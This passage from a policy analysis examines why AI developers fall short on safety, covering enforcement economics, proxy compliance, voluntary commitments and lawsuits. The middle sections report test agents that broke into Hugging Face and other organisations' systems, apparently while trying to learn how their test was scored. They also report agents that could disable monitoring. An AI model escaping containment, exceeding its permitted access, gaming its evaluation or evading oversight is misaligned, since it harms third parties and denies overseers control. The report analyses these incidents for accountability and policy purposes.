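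Cheaper safeguards need much less monitoring. The six weeks of outside testing in the first section's example cost $20 million, so a 2% chance of a $1.2 billion fine would be enough to make a developer of this size comply. But if skipping a safeguard were worth more than $1.2 billion, the maximum European fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. If the Commission catches one violation in ten and always imposes the maximum fine, it deters only violations worth less than 0.3% of a company's annual turnover.

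SB 53 sets its limit per violation, so the maximum penalty for repeated violations depends on how a court counts them. If each day without the safeguard were a separate violation, the maximum for 400 days would be $400 million, but only if the state detected and fined every one. In Europe, suppose that the developer skips the safeguard on three releases and gains $1.2 billion in total. If each release has a 15% chance of exposing the whole practice, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. If the Commission could impose three maximum fines, the expected penalty would be about $1.4 billion, and the developer would do better to comply. If it treated the three as one infringement with a single maximum fine, the expected penalty would be only about $460 million.

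Lost business can matter more than the fine, but only if customers find out, and a confidential report to a state office may never reach them. It is therefore better to give the fine, F, and the lost business, L, separate probabilities, p and q, so that the company complies when

C < pF + qL

If p is 10%, the maximum European penalty contributes an expected $120 million. The $800 million of lost business must then contribute the other $280 million, so q, the chance of publicity, must be above 35%. Publishing incident reports with company names would raise q without requiring more inspectors, but it might also make companies more reluctant to report.

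An order to withdraw a model could cost even more than a fine. If the EU supplied a fifth of this developer's revenue, losing that market for three months would cost $2 billion. As of December 2026, the Commission had not ordered a frontier developer to withdraw a model. A developer may doubt that it would, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

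### Companies and inspectors respond to each other

The calculation so far treats the chance of detection as fixed, but that chance depends on how developers behave. A regulator has little reason to pay for inspections if every developer complies. Once it stops inspecting, developers have little reason to comply, and the regulator soon has a reason to start again. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

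Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always detects a violation, and that finding one is worth $10 million to the regulator. The developer still gains $400 million from a violation and pays $1.2 billion if an inspector finds it. If either side behaved the same way every time, the other could take advantage, so in equilibrium both are unpredictable. The developer violates the rule 20% of the time, because at that rate the average value of an inspection (20% of $10 million) equals its cost. The regulator inspects one time in three, because at that rate the average penalty for a violation (one third of $1.2 billion) equals the developer's gain.

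Now suppose that a new law doubles the fine. The regulator then needs to inspect only one time in six, which saves it money, but the developer still violates the rule 20% of the time. If the cost of an inspection fell from $2 million to $1 million instead, violations would fall to 10%. This is an argument for spending on inspectors' skills and tools to make inspections cheaper, but it depends on the regulator deciding afresh each time whether to inspect.

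If a law required the regulator to inspect slightly more than a third of releases, the developer would always comply. A larger fine would be useful because fewer inspections would then be enough. But the inspections would never find a violation, so someone would eventually propose cutting them.

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied how to pay private inspectors of AI companies. They modelled a regulatory market, a proposal in which governments set safety targets and license private firms to check AI companies, and every AI company must hire one of these firms. Each inspector decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and AI companies see that decision before they decide how careful to be. In the main example, good tools catch an unsafe company 60% of the time and cost the inspector 1 unit of profit, while poor tools never catch one.

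In the model, paying inspectors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies learn to behave safely when they face an inspector with good tools, so that inspector catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while an inspector with poor tools breaks even. Inspectors therefore stop investing in good tools, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and his co-authors recommend "vigilant incentives", which are payments made to every inspector and taken back from those who miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, an inspector with good tools whose clients behave safely ends up 0.2 units ahead. An inspector with poor tools has unsafe clients, fails to catch them and loses the payment. The government only has to pay slightly more than the extra cost of good tools to make them worth buying.

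Bova and colleagues simulated 50 inspectors and 50 AI companies who copied their more successful peers. Vigilant incentives led many, but not all, inspectors to invest. Some companies drifted into behaving safely whatever the inspectors did. Some inspectors then grew complacent, and unsafe behaviour returned. The scheme also relies on someone discovering what an inspector missed, so the government still has to monitor AI companies itself.

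In this model, good inspection changes companies' behaviour only under some conditions. If the risk of disaster is high enough, companies are careful even without inspection, because a disaster would lose them the prize they are competing for. If the risk is low and skipping safety saves a lot of time, they skip it even when good inspectors are watching. Detection matters between these two cases, and better detection tools widen that range. The enforcement explanation therefore holds for only some safeguards, depending on how much time a company saves by skipping them and how likely it thinks a disaster is. The model's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to determine where real developers fall.

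### When the company controls the evidence

Even regular inspections may reveal only what a company chooses to show. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, examine what happens when a seller of AI systems largely controls the evidence against itself and its business customer finds it expensive to switch sellers. They call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the seller produces documents showing compliance without doing the safety work those documents are supposed to represent.

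The events in their model happen in order:

1. The seller decides how open to make its system to auditing, and how much to spend on reducing the risk of harm.
2. The customer sees both choices, adopts the system if it is open enough, and decides how closely to monitor it.
3. Harm either occurs or does not, and the regulator can penalise the seller only if there is usable evidence.

The seller makes its system only as open as it must to win the customer, because more openness would cost money and generate evidence against it. The customer monitors because evidence of harm helps it demand compensation or threaten to leave. If leaving is very expensive, the threat isn't credible and the customer has little reason to monitor. Less monitoring means less evidence, which lowers the seller's expected penalty and therefore its spending on safety.

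Write θ for the probability of harm if the seller does nothing, and e for the amount by which it reduces that probability. Let p be the chance that the seller's own openness and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ (delta) the extra exposure that comes from auditors the seller does not control. The seller's expected penalty is F(θ − e)(p + Δ), where F is the size of the penalty, and reducing harm costs it ke²/2, so that each further reduction is more expensive than the last. If the customer does not monitor at all, the seller minimises its total cost by choosing

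e = F(p + Δ)/k

or by removing the risk completely, if the formula gives more than θ. A customer that does monitor raises e further, partly because the seller knows that a safer system will attract less scrutiny.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, θ is 60%, F and k are both 1, and it would be best for society to remove the risk completely. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the seller reduces the probability of harm only to 37%. Much lower switching costs bring it down to 27%. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero, and an audit exposure of about 0.42 would be enough however high the switching costs were. The seller's documents are equally good in all three cases, so a regulator that read only them could not tell the cases apart.

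The European AI Office's powers also differ in this way. When it requests documents, it relies on evidence that the developer produces, whereas an evaluation by independent experts adds to Δ. The August 2026 requests relied on developers' evidence, although some of the questions were about outside evaluation. SB 53 also relies mostly on evidence from the developer, except when an employee reports something.

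Customer monitoring probably helps even less with the worst risks. In the model, a customer monitors less when it bears less of the harm, and most victims of a biological attack or a cyberattack would have no connection to the company that bought the AI system. Making it easier to change suppliers would then do little to reduce these risks, and prevention would depend mostly on independent audits.

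The formula also fits the incentive explanation. Only the ratio of F to k matters, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving the cost of safety. The model is therefore better at showing why independent evidence matters than at showing that weak enforcement is the main cause. It includes only one seller, with no rivals and no long-term reputation to protect, and Burnat and Davidson present the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate. They also warn that audits can themselves become proxy compliance, since an auditor and its client may both be content with the appearance of rigour.

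### Companies that comply without much threat

If companies often comply when the expected fine is close to zero, small fines alone cannot explain safety shortfalls. Environmental inspectors in the United States seldom visited many polluting plants and seldom fined those they found breaking the rules, yet most plants seemed to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation for it in the 1980s. Similarly, in AI, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before SB 53 or the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied to it.

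Harrington answered that a regulator can treat companies differently according to their records. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year, and a regulator checks companies with good records only one year in ten. A company that fails a check pays no fine, but it spends the next five years under close supervision, which costs it an extra $30 million a year. Skipping the safeguard for a year saves $10 million but brings a 10% chance of losing $150 million, an expected loss of $15 million. The company therefore complies, although an observer who looked only at fines would conclude that there was no penalty.

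The EU has the beginnings of such a system. Christoph notes that companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more trust from the Commission, while those that don't can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. But signing the code doesn't show that a company has a good safety record. The arrangement would work as Harrington described only if the AI Office also caught signatories breaking the rules and moved them into the stricter group.

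The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. Much of the evidence of compliance came from the plants' own reports, which a regulator that rarely visits has few ways to check. Some plants may have complied because the equipment was already installed and cheap to run.

None of this explains why a company would keep a voluntary promise when no regulator has authority over the company, because there is no stricter group to join. Defenders of the enforcement explanation can still point to reputation. If reputation is the main reason companies keep these promises, they should keep visible ones, such as publishing a framework, more reliably than hidden ones, such as protecting model weights from theft.

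## Mistakes and unclear standards as a third explanation

A company can fall short on safety without anyone deciding to, even when it has no motive to and inspectors are in place. Engineers can misjudge what a new model can do, a contractor can set up a test wrongly, or a rule can be so vague that careful people disagree about whether the company broke it. The first two explanations leave out these cases, since both assume that a developer knows it is falling short and does so for its own benefit.

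If mistakes are the main cause, we would expect careful companies to have shortfalls as well as careless ones, and cheap safeguards to fail about as often as expensive ones. We would also expect the failures to surprise the companies, and a company to stop making a particular mistake once it understands what went wrong.

### Standards that are hard to break clearly

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who advised the Trump White House in 2025, argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to set optimal standards. SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to determine which models it covers. If a developer learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth as many operations, the law would not cover it until someone lowered the threshold.

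Lawmakers can avoid this problem by writing a general duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care. A general duty goes out of date less quickly, but a developer can't be sure what it requires until courts have decided some cases. SB 53 partly avoids the choice by holding each large developer to its own published framework, but this still leaves room for dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

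Older laws can be just as unclear when an AI system does the damage. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says that hacking a website is an offence only if the hacker does it knowingly. If a model breaks into a company that its developer never meant to attack, it is hard to say who acted knowingly.

Ball's argument is stronger for technical methods, such as how to isolate a model during a test, than for results. A developer does not need a detailed standard to know that a safety test should not lead to a break-in at another company. Vague rules can therefore explain why people argue about which law a developer broke, but they do less to explain why the break-in happened.

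### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic's disclosure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
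|---|---|---|
| Date of the breaches | 11–13 July | during tests dating back to April |
| Victims | Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets | three outside organisations |
| Who found out | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 30 July |
| Cause the company gave | models with reduced safeguards acted against the goals of their tasks | faulty configuration of the tests |

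OpenAI gave its fullest account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It reported that the agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure, and that a research model it had never released was mainly responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' skill at cyberattacks.

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

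Some of this fits the view that the attack was a mistake. OpenAI had nothing to gain from an attack on Hugging Face, and the agents' apparent aim served no business purpose. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented". OpenAI had an obvious reason to say so, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the same word in a post quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked OpenAI to publish the details of the hack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

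But the relevant gain is what a company saves by taking fewer precautions, not what it gets from an attack. The evidence on that point is worse for OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If those researchers had raised the matter before July, OpenAI had not simply overlooked the need for monitoring.

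Anthropic's explanation is closer to a simple mistake, since anyone can misconfigure a test. However, the same kind of fault caused breaches involving three organisations, and the earliest tests took place about three months or more before the disclosure. It is fair to ask why Anthropic had no routine check that would have revealed the first breach. Its announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so the publicity may have prompted the company to look.

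Meta later said it had also found its AI systems breaking into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The spread of incidents across companies suggests that developers in general did not know how to contain their newest agents, though shared commercial pressure could also explain it.

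### California blames OpenAI's culture

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called it "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleged, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is the incentive explanation.

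Bonta made two legal claims:

- Unfair competition: California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- Public nuisance: this covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

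Neither of the two claims is made under SB 53, but a breach of it could still matter because a plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful. However, an attack that damages computers and injures nobody falls outside most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, as the first section explained, while the older laws do not depend on that definition.

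They also carry much smaller penalties for each violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each entity per customer who relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing how the company works, either of which could cost far more than $400,000.

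Some of the lawsuit's allegations also fit the enforcement explanation. Bonta accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. NPR reported that the state also accused the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If these allegations are true, the state had trouble finding out what had happened even after it knew which company to investigate.

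Bonta alleged in the complaint that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. That wording leaves the cause open. Ignoring a warning is a choice, but a company may miss one by mistake or because too few people were watching. IBTimes UK reported one possible warning, an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If they did, either OpenAI knew at the time and can't present the July attack as a complete surprise, or its monitoring had already failed.

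OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He added that it had cooperated with the Attorney General and would continue to do so. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

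If every major developer has the same problem, OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation, but the problem may still have been avoidable. All the developers compete in the same market, and until recently none of them faced an inspector who could examine their tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through written instructions. These practices could be common because nobody knows better ones, or because they are cheap.

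An American appeals court rejected a similar argument in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. California is not suing OpenAI for negligence, so the case is only a loose guide, but it shows why "everyone has this problem" may not be an adequate defence.

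Four advocacy groups treated the problem as industry-wide in a separate lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, dated 12 November 2026, cites news reports of other incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's vote-count data, both involving Anthropic's models. The groups want a court order and have not asked for damages.

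### Federal and European inquiries

On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. In an inquiry into several companies, investigators could compare how they run similar tests, which is harder in a lawsuit against one company.

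In Europe, both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) described that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not independently verified it.

On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The same people said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the two companies' replies.

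The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts the companies' tests beyond the Commission's reach. One way around this, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption probably helps OpenAI most, because the model mainly responsible for its incident was never on sale. It would be harder to use for a model that customers could already buy.

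Even if the Act applies, a company that took proper care and still made a mistake should not be fined, because a fine requires intent or negligence. The Commission would have to decide whether each company's mistake was careless, which is also the question that separates the third explanation from the incentive and enforcement explanations.

### Why a mistake may still have a cause

People who favor the incentive explanation can accept that nobody intended a particular mistake, but they argue that a company chooses how much to spend on preventing mistakes and that competition reduces that amount.

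Suppose a second engineer could check each test before it starts, at a cost of $50,000, and cut the chance of an escape from 1% to 0.2%. An escape would do $20 million of harm, of which $2 million would fall on the developer. The check would prevent $160,000 of expected harm per test, so it is worth paying for. But it would save the developer only $16,000, so a company that considers only its own costs would skip it and should expect one escape per 100 tests. The engineer's error would be an honest mistake, but the company would have decided not to pay for the check that would probably have caught it.

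Penalties can therefore reduce mistakes as well as deliberate violations. In this example, the second engineer becomes worth hiring if each escape costs the developer more than $6.25 million, so an additional expected penalty of just over $4.25 million would be enough. This works only if the developer must also pay for unintended escapes. If the law punished only deliberate breaches, the developer would still skip the check.

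Those who blame weak enforcement can instead reply that people are bad at finding their own mistakes. If a developer's reviewers miss one faulty test in five, and outside reviewers also miss one in five but for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in 25. The benefit is smaller if both groups tend to miss the same faults. If the outside reviewers miss half of the faulty tests that the developer's reviewers missed, one faulty test in ten still gets through.

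The Hugging Face attack gives this reply some support, because an outsider noticed the problem before OpenAI did. But that outsider was the victim, and the damage had already happened. An inspector would have needed to find the weakness before the test began or watch the test as it ran.

People who attribute safety shortfalls to mistakes can answer that some errors will survive any reasonable amount of care and any number of inspectors. Two OpenAI findings reported by the Associated Press support this argument. In October the company said it had discovered that agents in internal use could disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. If developers with full access to their own systems struggle to monitor them, an occasional inspector may do no better. But the findings also make the next incident harder to excuse, because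 a developer that knows its monitoring is unreliable can run fewer dangerous tests until the monitoring improves.

### How to tell an honest mistake from a careless one

The number of incidents means little by itself. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 tests would be a failure rate of 8%, while 80 in a million would be less than 0.01%. The total also depends on what a company counts and how thoroughly it searches its records, so a careful company could look worse than a careless one. IBTimes UK noted that OpenAI's figure comes from its own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

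Other evidence would be more useful, and the three explanations lead us to expect different things from it.

| Evidence | Honest mistake | Too little spending on care | No outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from before the incident | nobody had thought of the missing precaution, or staff tried to apply it and failed | staff proposed it and managers refused because of cost or delay | the fault was visible, but only insiders could have seen it |
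| Timing | no connection with deadlines | more faults just before a release or when a rival is close | more faults in tests that outsiders never see |
| After the first incident | the same fault seldom returns | the fault returns if fixing it is expensive | the fault returns unless somebody outside checks |
| Differences between companies | little connection with spending or outside access | fewer faults at companies that spend more on each test | fewer faults at companies that give outside evaluators access |

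The most direct evidence would be messages and budgets from before July 2026. OpenAI's researchers thought certain monitoring was important, so investigators could ask when they said so, who decided against it and what reason that person gave. If a manager wrote that the monitoring would delay a release by a month, that would strongly support the incentive explanation. If the team had agreed to install the monitoring but did it incorrectly, the mistake explanation would be more likely. California could obtain such records through its lawsuit.

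Investigators would have to allow for hindsight, because the missing precaution looks obvious after an accident. A company may have considered 50 precautions and reasonably rejected 40, but people will remember only the one that would have prevented the accident. A fairer test is to consider all 50 as they appeared at the time and ask whether the company regularly rejected ones that cost less than the harm they could be expected to prevent.

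In an August statement quoted in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026), OpenAI said it was responding to the attack by creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, tightening control of model weights and using significantly more computing power for monitoring. Some of these measures may have required new research, but restricting internet access is an old precaution, and OpenAI could probably have increased monitoring in June by diverting computing power from other uses. To the extent that these measures were already available and would have stopped the attack, it looks less like an unavoidable mistake and more like the result of a decision to spend too little on precautions.

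## Which safety promises AI companies have kept and broken

The incentive explanation predicts that developers will mostly break promises that are expensive to keep, even if everyone can check them, while the enforcement explanation predicts that they will mostly break promises that almost nobody can check, even if they are cheap to keep. A broken promise that is both expensive and hard to check does little to distinguish the explanations, because both predict it. The useful cases are expensive promises that anyone can check and cheap ones that almost nobody can.

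### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, the indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. A company that had done the work but published nothing about it therefore scored 0, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish.

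Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For instance, the signatories had promised to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

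The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had only about five months between signing and the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%, or four indicators. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. A late start probably doesn't explain that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

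The six highest scores went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Several of the six are competing hardest to build the best models, so competing does not by itself make a company worse at keeping promises. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the other ten mostly do not develop models, and the commitments fitted them badly.

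### Sorting the promises by cost and visibility

The table sorts the eight commitments by how burdensome they are to keep and how easily an outsider can check them. These ratings are this report's judgement, not a finding of Wang and colleagues. The averages for the six forum members are calculated from the paper's scores for each company.

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | Ease of checking | Average, all 16 companies | Average, six forum members |
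|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | medium | easy | 92% | 100% |
| Reporting publicly on models | low | easy | 64% | 81% |
| Research on risks to society | medium | partial | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | low | hard | 53% | 83% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | high | partial | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | medium | easy | 35% | 50% |
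| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | low | easy | 34% | 75% |
| Security of model weights | high | hard | 17% or 23% | 44% |

The top score partly reflects the half of the companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

Weight security ranks last under both averages, which differ only because of Palantir's score. The average is 17% if Palantir is one of 11 companies with no points, as in the paper's text, and 22.9% if it has full marks, as in the paper's table.

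Protecting weights is expensive and hard to check, so developer incentives and weak enforcement both predict the low score. Companies that do protect their weights may also score low, because describing their defences in detail could help an attacker. Suppose 60% of companies secure their weights and 60% report on their models. If 90% of the companies that report leave public proof, but only 30% of those with secure weights do, the scores will be 54% for reporting and 18% for security, a difference due entirely to what companies publish.

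Some of the zeros probably reflect missing documents. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for having outsiders test their models, but not the point for internal testing. It would be odd for a company to invite outside testers without running any tests of its own.

Comparing indicators within a single commitment avoids part of this problem. All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations. Anyone can check whether a company has published either, so visibility can't explain the difference. Companies may be less willing to publish safety evaluations because these take work and may contain bad news, while a list of capabilities is also an advertisement. However, five of the six forum members published safety evaluations and none of the other ten companies did. The contrast is therefore more informative about companies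 outside the frontier race than about those in it.

Information sharing is weak evidence for the enforcement explanation, because the less visible step was again the more demanding one. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum, which is a public act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got one for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Those agreements require much more of a company than attending meetings.

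Neither developer incentives nor weak enforcement explains the 34% score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Such a scheme is cheap for a large company and works only if the company advertises it, yet eight companies scored zero. Some of them may have thought the promise had little to do with their business. Wang and colleagues concluded that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, which is closer to a third explanation, unclear standards.

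A high score can also mislead. A year after the first companies signed, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He noted that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its scheme, so either OpenAI had changed it by the end of 2024 or the two assessments used different standards.

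OpenAI also got full marks for testing. But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through its internal tests of the model GPT-4o in one week, and quotes an OpenAI whistleblower: "We basically failed at the process." Rushing the tests saved time before a launch, as the incentive explanation predicts. The problem became public only because an insider talked, which fits the enforcement explanation.

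### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides more recent evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, worries that competition may reward profits over safety. It tries to counter this by making companies' safety practices easy to compare, so that poor practices damage a company's reputation. The Index is therefore an attempt to raise L in the first section's condition.

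Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence was mostly public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade is an average on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table adds scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition from a year earlier.

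| Company | Score, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | F | 0.47 |
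| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers' most important finding here is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. A pause is about the most expensive thing a developer can promise, and outsiders can easily see when a company rewrites the promise because the new version is public. Cases like this help distinguish the incentive explanation from the enforcement explanation, and the companies did what the incentive explanation predicts.

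Defenders of the enforcement explanation can reply that public visibility only matters if somebody acts on what they see. No regulator could fine a company for dropping a pause pledge, and the damage to its reputation seems to have been small. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for removing its pledge, but it still came first, with the same C+ as in December.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The Future of Life Institute found that some of these frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Companies therefore wrote more where the law required a document, while promising less on expensive measures that it didn't require. Either developer incentives or weak enforcement could explain this, since the documents were both cheaper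 to provide and easier to enforce.

The Index shares the main weakness of the White House study. The Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it did not grade spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, and the Institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies like itself that release their model weights, because its customers add their own safety controls.

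Public documents can miss a lot about a company's safety. The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with outside testers. About five weeks after the Index's evidence cutoff, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. A company can be good at measuring what a model could do but bad at containing it during tests. The reviewers had seen a related weakness and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model widely inside the company before doing so.

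### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

Safeguards for internal use were already in dispute. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that the company's own framework required. The Midas Project campaigns on violations and reports the ones it finds, so we can't tell from its accusations how often developers keep their rules. But anyone can compare this accusation with OpenAI's own documents.

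OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a table of dangerous capabilities, with one column for the risks and another for the safeguards. For a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires:

- security controls, which protect the model from theft;
- safeguards against misuse, if people outside OpenAI will use the model;
- safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, if OpenAI will use it on a large scale internally.

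The column lists no other condition for the misalignment safeguards, but the column on risks includes one. It describes the risk that a model might get around the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to control it, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model, OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests.

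*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the accusation by calling the framework's wording ambiguous and arguing that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

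Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. In the system card, OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks, although a model can improve without reaching a threshold.

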